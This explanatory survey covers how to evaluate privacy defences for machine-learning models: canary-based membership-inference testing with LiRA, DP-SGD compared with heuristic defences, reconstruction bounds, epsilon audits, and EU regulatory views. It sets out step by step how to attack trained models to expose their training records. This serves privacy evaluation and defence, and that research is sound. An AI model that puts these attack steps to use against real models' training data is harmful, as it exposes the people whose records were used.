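Researchers usually judge deduplication and filtering by how much a model leaks on average, whereas differential privacy (DP) limits the risk to every record. A fair comparison must apply the same test to both kinds of defence, using the records most at risk.

### Why averages hide the most exposed record

*Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) illustrates the problem with an absurd defence called "name and shame". It reveals whether one particular person's record was in the training data and nothing about anyone else. With 50,000 records, an attacker who exploits it beats random guessing by at most 0.002 percentage points, so the defence passes any test based on averages. Adding more people to the dataset improves its score further but gives that one person no privacy.

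Ordinary training has a less extreme form of the same problem. Aerni and colleagues used 20,000 image classifiers, each trained on a random half of CIFAR-10, to measure the risk to each image separately. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a membership test identified 4% of the training images on average, but identified the most exposed image 99.9% of the time. The images most at risk were mislabelled, ambiguous or odd, such as people labelled "truck" or a boat on land. The choice of test records matters for text too, which is why Diwan and colleagues found memorization in VaultGemma where Google, testing a random sample, had found none.

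### Planting records to find the worst case

Few researchers can train 20,000 models for every defence they want to test, so Aerni and colleagues approximate the worst case with planted records, known as canaries.

1. Replace 500 of the 50,000 training images with canaries that should be about as exposed as the worst real image, such as pictures with random wrong labels.
2. Train 64 models. Put each canary into a random half of them and keep the other 49,500 images the same throughout.
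3. Choose one model as the target. For each canary, compare the scores of the other models that trained on it with the scores of those that did not.
4. Work out which of the two groups the target's own score fits better. This is the likelihood ratio attack, or LiRA, one of the strongest membership tests.
5. Repeat with every model as the target. Set the threshold so that the test wrongly flags 0.1% of the absent canaries, and report the share of present canaries it catches.

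This gives 32,000 guesses, about half of them on absent canaries, so the test may make about 16 false accusations. Mislabelled canaries worked better than the 500 most exposed real images would have. The attack caught 63% of those images, because the risk falls quickly after the first few, but it caught mislabelled canaries at close to the 99.9% rate for the most exposed image.

The attack and the canaries also have to suit the defence. The HAMP defence, for example, scrambles the model's confidence scores, which LiRA relies on. Aerni and colleagues therefore ignored the scores and checked which of 18 slightly shifted or flipped copies of an image the model classified correctly. This nearly tripled the attack's success on ordinary images.

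### Five heuristic defences against DP-SGD

The table compares five heuristic defences with DP-SGD. The second column gives the success rate of standard LiRA on random images, and the third gives the success rate of the adapted attack on canaries, both at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

| Defence | Random images | Canaries | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.4% | 100% | 94.1% |
| HAMP: hides confidence scores | 2.1% | 28.5% | 88.0% |
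| RelaxLoss: keeps the training loss from falling too low | 2.2% | 74.1% | 88.6% |
| Self-supervised learning, SimCLR version | 5.8% | 40.6% | 88.1% |
| Self-supervised learning, MoCo version | 2.0% | 65.0% | 88.4% |
| DFKD: trains the final model on synthetic images | 1.3% | 72.2% | 91.8% |
| SELENA: learns each label from models that never saw the image | 6.8% | 52.7% | 92.9% |
| DP-SGD, ε above 3,000 | 0.7% | 2.7% | 88.3% |
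| DP-SGD, ε above 10⁸ | 2.2% | 9.5% | 91.1% |
| DP-SGD with still less noise | 4.8% | 63.2% | 91.8% |

DFKD appears to be the safest heuristic defence when tested on random images, but it is the second worst on canaries. Its developers had reason to expect privacy because the final model is never trained on real images, but the first model's memorized mistakes passed into the synthetic images. At about 88% accuracy, DP-SGD leaked a tenth as much as HAMP, the best heuristic method. The two self-supervised results assume an attacker who can inspect the model's internals, so they come from a harsher test than the others.

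DP-SGD's advantage disappears at the top of the accuracy range. Raising its accuracy from 91.1% to 91.8% increased its leakage from 9.5% to 63.2%, close to DFKD's figure at the same accuracy. SELENA's lower figure is an artefact of the test. A mislabelled canary leaks through a near-copy of the same image, and the near-copy was present only half of the time, which capped the measured leakage at about 50%. When the near-copy was always present, the measured leakage was 99.7%.

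Aerni and colleagues did not try the same trick on DP-SGD, which they tested with mislabelled, out-of-place and blank images. Group privacy suggests that duplicates are a weak point of DP-SGD too, and they are far more common in web text than in CIFAR-10. The five heuristic defences also did not include deduplication or filtering. The experiment is therefore good evidence that developers should test text defences this way, but it does little to show which defence would perform best.

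There is a second obstacle to applying this result to language models. On CIFAR-10, DP-SGD with very little noise lowered accuracy by three percentage points, which still meant about 50% more errors. The scaling laws of McKenna and colleagues showed that a developer cannot add a little noise to the usual training plan for a language model and expect an equally small drop in performance. Hubble, with its planted biographies, is the closest thing to a canary test for language models, but it did not compare its results with DP training.

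### What a large ε can still prove

Even when ε is too large to limit membership inference, it may still limit reconstruction, where the attacker has to work out what a record contains. Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*, gave a general form of the phone-number calculation in the first section. If an attacker who knows every other record could guess the missing one with probability κ (kappa) without seeing the model, then seeing it raises the probability to at most

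κ × e^ε,

plus δ where the guarantee has one. The bound becomes empty once ε reaches the natural logarithm of 1/κ.

| What the attacker wants | Chance of guessing it, κ | ε at which the bound reaches 100% |
|---|---|---|
| One of two equally likely answers | 1/2 | 0.7 |
| One of 10,000 equally likely names | 1/10,000 | 9.2 |
| A random ten-digit phone number | 10⁻¹⁰ | 23 |
| A random password of 16 letters and digits | 2 × 10⁻²⁹ | 66 |

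So an ε of 20 can protect a phone number but give no protection to a diagnosis. Balle and colleagues also proved a converse result, that an algorithm must satisfy DP if it prevents exact reconstruction even when the attacker has narrowed the record down to two candidates. The ε depends on how well the algorithm prevents reconstruction. Reconstruction and membership inference therefore differ only in what the attacker does not already know.

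In their experiments, they trained a second network to reconstruct the one training image the attacker lacked from a classifier's parameters. The network produced recognisable images without DP, but failed with it, even at large values of ε that barely reduced the classifier's accuracy. At small values, it produced convincing digits that didn't match the missing image. But the attack also failed without DP if the attacker didn't know the classifier's starting parameters, so its failure under DP is weak evidence of what noise can prevent.

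The formula above uses only ε, and a single value of ε is a crude summary of how much protection the noise gives. Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy*, use the whole curve that describes the best possible membership test at every false-positive rate. They prove that the curve, read at a false-positive rate equal to the attacker's chance of success without the release, gives the highest possible chance of success with the release.

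For the state-level data from the 2020 census, with ε = 10.6, the upper limit on an attacker's gain over guessing is more than 99 percentage points under a standard calculation, 73 under an earlier refinement and 52 under the full curve. With Gaussian noise of that strength, the curve also shows that a membership test with a 1% false positive rate can catch at most 18% of members. The limit calculated from ε alone, as in the first section, would be nearly all of them. Someone with a 1 in 10,000 chance of guessing a secret could raise that chance to about 1%. An ε of around 10 is therefore a better guarantee than it looks, provided that the developer publishes enough detail for others to calculate the curve.

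The same method can reduce the accuracy lost to a strict guarantee. Kulynych and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 to classify film reviews while limiting the attacker's gain to 15 points. The older calculation required so much noise that the model reached only 52% accuracy, barely better than chance. The tighter calculation alone raised accuracy to 70%. SYNTHIA's *Making Privacy Guarantees Meaningful in Synthetic Data*, an interview with two members of the team, mentions another setting in which an apparent risk of 99% fell to 26%.

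Some of their figures are easy to misread. For a disease that one person in 10,000 has, they put the attacker's gain below 0.001 percentage points. Under their definition, an attacker who declares everyone healthy is already right 99.99% of the time, so the small gain is little evidence of how well the one patient is protected. Kulynych and colleagues warn of a related danger, that an organisation could choose an unrealistically low starting risk and present the result as strong privacy.

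### The medical imaging experiments

Ziller, Mueller and colleagues (2023), in *Reconciling AI Performance and Data Reconstruction Resilience for Medical Imaging*, compared proven bounds with an actual attack. The table shows two of their datasets, RadImageNet (1.3 million scans) and HAM10000 (about 10,000 pictures of skin lesions). The score is a correlation between predictions and diagnoses, where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

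| Dataset | ε | Score | Proven limit on reconstruction | Images the attack recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RadImageNet | 8 | 68.8 | 0.04% | 0% |
| | 32 | 70.0 | 13% | 0% |
| | 10¹² | 70.8 | 100% | 0% |
| | No DP | 71.8 | 100% | 100% |
| HAM10000 | 8 | 37.5 | 1.2% | 0% |
| | 20 | 42.8 | 22% | 0% |
| | 10⁹ | 52.0 | 100% | 0% |
| | No DP | 51.7 | 100% | 100% |

With a million images, an ε of 8 gave a low proven risk and a modest loss of accuracy. With the smaller dataset, no ε achieved both, and only an ε of a billion preserved accuracy. Ziller and colleagues conclude that training on sensitive data without any DP is negligent, because even very little noise stopped the attack.

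The attack was strong in that a dishonest server coordinating training across several hospitals could choose the network and process one image at a time to make copying easier. With the normal batch size on RadImageNet, the attack recovered fewer than 5% of the images even without DP. Ziller and colleagues accept that a future attack may come closer to the theoretical limit, and warn against treating their results as permission to use any ε.

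### Is it still differential privacy?

The theory gives useful limits for long secrets when ε is perhaps 10 to 60. The most striking experiments use far larger values, and at an ε of 10⁹ the theory gives no useful limit, even for a picture that takes several million bits to describe. The remaining evidence of protection is that known attacks fail, which is the same kind of evidence that supports deduplication. Aerni and colleagues acknowledge this and call their DP-SGD baselines purely empirical defences.

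A developer who advertised such a model as differentially private would therefore mislead people, even though the claim is technically true. The sudden jump in leakage between 91.1% and 91.8% accuracy is a practical worry because no theorem showed where the protection would fail, and only an attack on well-chosen canaries revealed it. Membership in the training data can also be sensitive in itself, for example if all the records come from an addiction clinic.

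Noise has one advantage over other heuristics, because the same software can provide a real guarantee. A developer who later gets more data, or needs stronger protection, can increase the noise until the bound becomes meaningful, which no setting of a deduplication program can do. This is a good argument for using DP-SGD with a large ε where the alternative is no protection, but the developer should then report the results of attacks and avoid the word "guarantee".

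### Membership inference on language models

LiRA needs many reference models, so researchers long tried weaker attacks on language models, and these often did no better than guessing. It was unclear whether the attacks were too weak or membership inference itself didn't work on language models. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) partly answered this in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. They trained more than 4,000 models like GPT-2 on web pages from C4 and used 128 reference models for each attack. They trained the target models for one pass over the data, on about 20 tokens per parameter.

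| Parameters | AUC of the attack |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.59 |
| 85 million | 0.70 |
| 302 million | 0.69 |
| 489 million | 0.55 |
| 604 million | 0.65 |
| 1 billion | 0.55 |

The attack clearly works, but not well. Risk rose with model size when the dataset was fixed, but not consistently when the dataset grew with the model. Training repeatedly on the same data also increased the risk. For a model with 140 million parameters, the attack's AUC rose from 0.57 after one pass over the data to 0.80 after ten.

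An AUC is an average, however, so Aerni and colleagues' objection applies to these figures too. Hayes and colleagues also examined individual records and found that longer texts, and those seen late in training, were generally easier to identify. For many other records, the attack's result was close to chance and could change with the order of the batches. They used ordinary web pages and planted no canaries, so a low AUC does not show that an unusual page was safe.

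They also found that 713 of the 1,000 texts LiRA ranked as the most likely members for one model really were in its training data. Yet an attacker would have needed about 230,000 attempts to extract even the easiest of them with 90% confidence. This supports the argument for large ε, since it suggests that an attacker can detect that a model was trained on a text long before they can extract the text.

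An attacker may learn little from even a successful membership test if few of the candidates are members. In the table above, the attack on DP-SGD has a 9.5% success rate at 0.1% false positives. At those rates, 99% of the flagged records are correct if half of the candidates are members, but only 49% are if one in a hundred is. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) makes this correction and others, and concludes that earlier work had overstated the attack's precision on models trained to avoid overfitting. It recommends LiRA for ranking records by risk rather than for picking out a few certain members. It also claims that standard measures against overfitting give strong protection without reducing accuracy. That claim needs testing with canaries adapted to those measures before anyone relies on it for the most exposed records.

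### Estimating ε from below

A privacy accountant calculates an upper limit on leakage, and an audit measures a lower one. Rearranging the inequality from the first section gives the smallest ε consistent with an attack's results:

ε ≥ ln((true-positive rate − δ) / false-positive rate).

For the two DP-SGD models that Aerni and colleagues trained with less noise, this gives an ε of at least 3.3 for the one with a calculated ε above 3,000 and at least 4.6 for the one above 10⁸, ignoring sampling error. Neither number should be reported as the model's privacy level, because a better attack could raise it. The test could not have produced a much higher bound, since at a false-positive rate of 0.1% even a perfect attack would give a bound of only 6.9. Proving that ε is at least 10 takes tens of thousands of trials.

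Attacks on finished models reveal much less leakage than the calculated ε allows. But according to Kulynych and colleagues, attacks under the strong assumptions of the DP definition come close to that limit, so the privacy accounting is nearly exact.

Audits are most useful for catching mistakes. If a developer claims an ε of 2 and an audit shows it is at least 4, the software has a bug or the accounting is wrong. Nobody can train 64 copies of a frontier model for an audit, but Aerni and colleagues describe a method that plants many canaries in a single run, though its estimates are looser. *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (2025) predicts LiRA's success from a simpler attack based on the model's own losses. This method gives one figure for the whole model, so it cannot replace a search for the most exposed records.

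### What European regulators ask for

Under EU law, a developer has a strong reason to prove that a model leaks nothing, because data protection rules do not apply to an anonymous model. In Opinion 28/2024, issued in December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, said that models are not anonymous by nature. A model qualifies only if the likelihood is insignificant that someone could extract the personal data of any person whose data was used in training, or obtain such data through queries, even by accident. Authorities must consider every means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

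The opinion leaves the choice of evidence fairly open. It mentions the selection and cleaning of training data, privacy techniques such as DP, and tests against current attacks, including membership inference, reconstruction and the repetition of training text. It also covers who ran the tests, how, and how extensively. It sets no maximum ε or acceptable leakage rate.

A formal bound alone would probably not be enough. A small ε covering everything about one person would be the best available evidence, but the authority could still ask for tests showing that the software works as the proof assumes. The privacy unit is a bigger difficulty. Kulynych and colleagues point out that if the unit is a document, their bounds describe the risk to a document, while the opinion is about people. VaultGemma's guarantee has the same limitation because it covers sequences.

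Measured tests could be enough in principle, since the law covers reasonably likely means and not every conceivable attack. But the condition applies to any person, so a low average risk would be weak evidence, and a developer would need something like the canary tests above. A defence with a large ε would also have to rely on measured tests. A reconstruction bound would help if it is still meaningful at that ε, because it addresses extraction directly. SYNTHIA notes that guidelines from the International Organization for Standardization and the European Medicines Agency also refer to the risk of re-identification or inference, which ε alone doesn't express.

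Two later judgments bear on the question, though neither court had to decide how small the risk of extraction must be before it is insignificant. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case between the European Data Protection Supervisor and the Single Resolution Board, that pseudonymised data are not always personal data for a recipient, because it depends on whether that recipient can reasonably identify the people concerned. By analogy, a company that can only send queries to a model may have a better case for treating it as anonymous than the developer who holds the training data. In November 2025 a Munich court held in a copyright case against OpenAI that song lyrics a model had memorised counted as copies within it, which makes it harder to argue that a model's parameters never contain training text.
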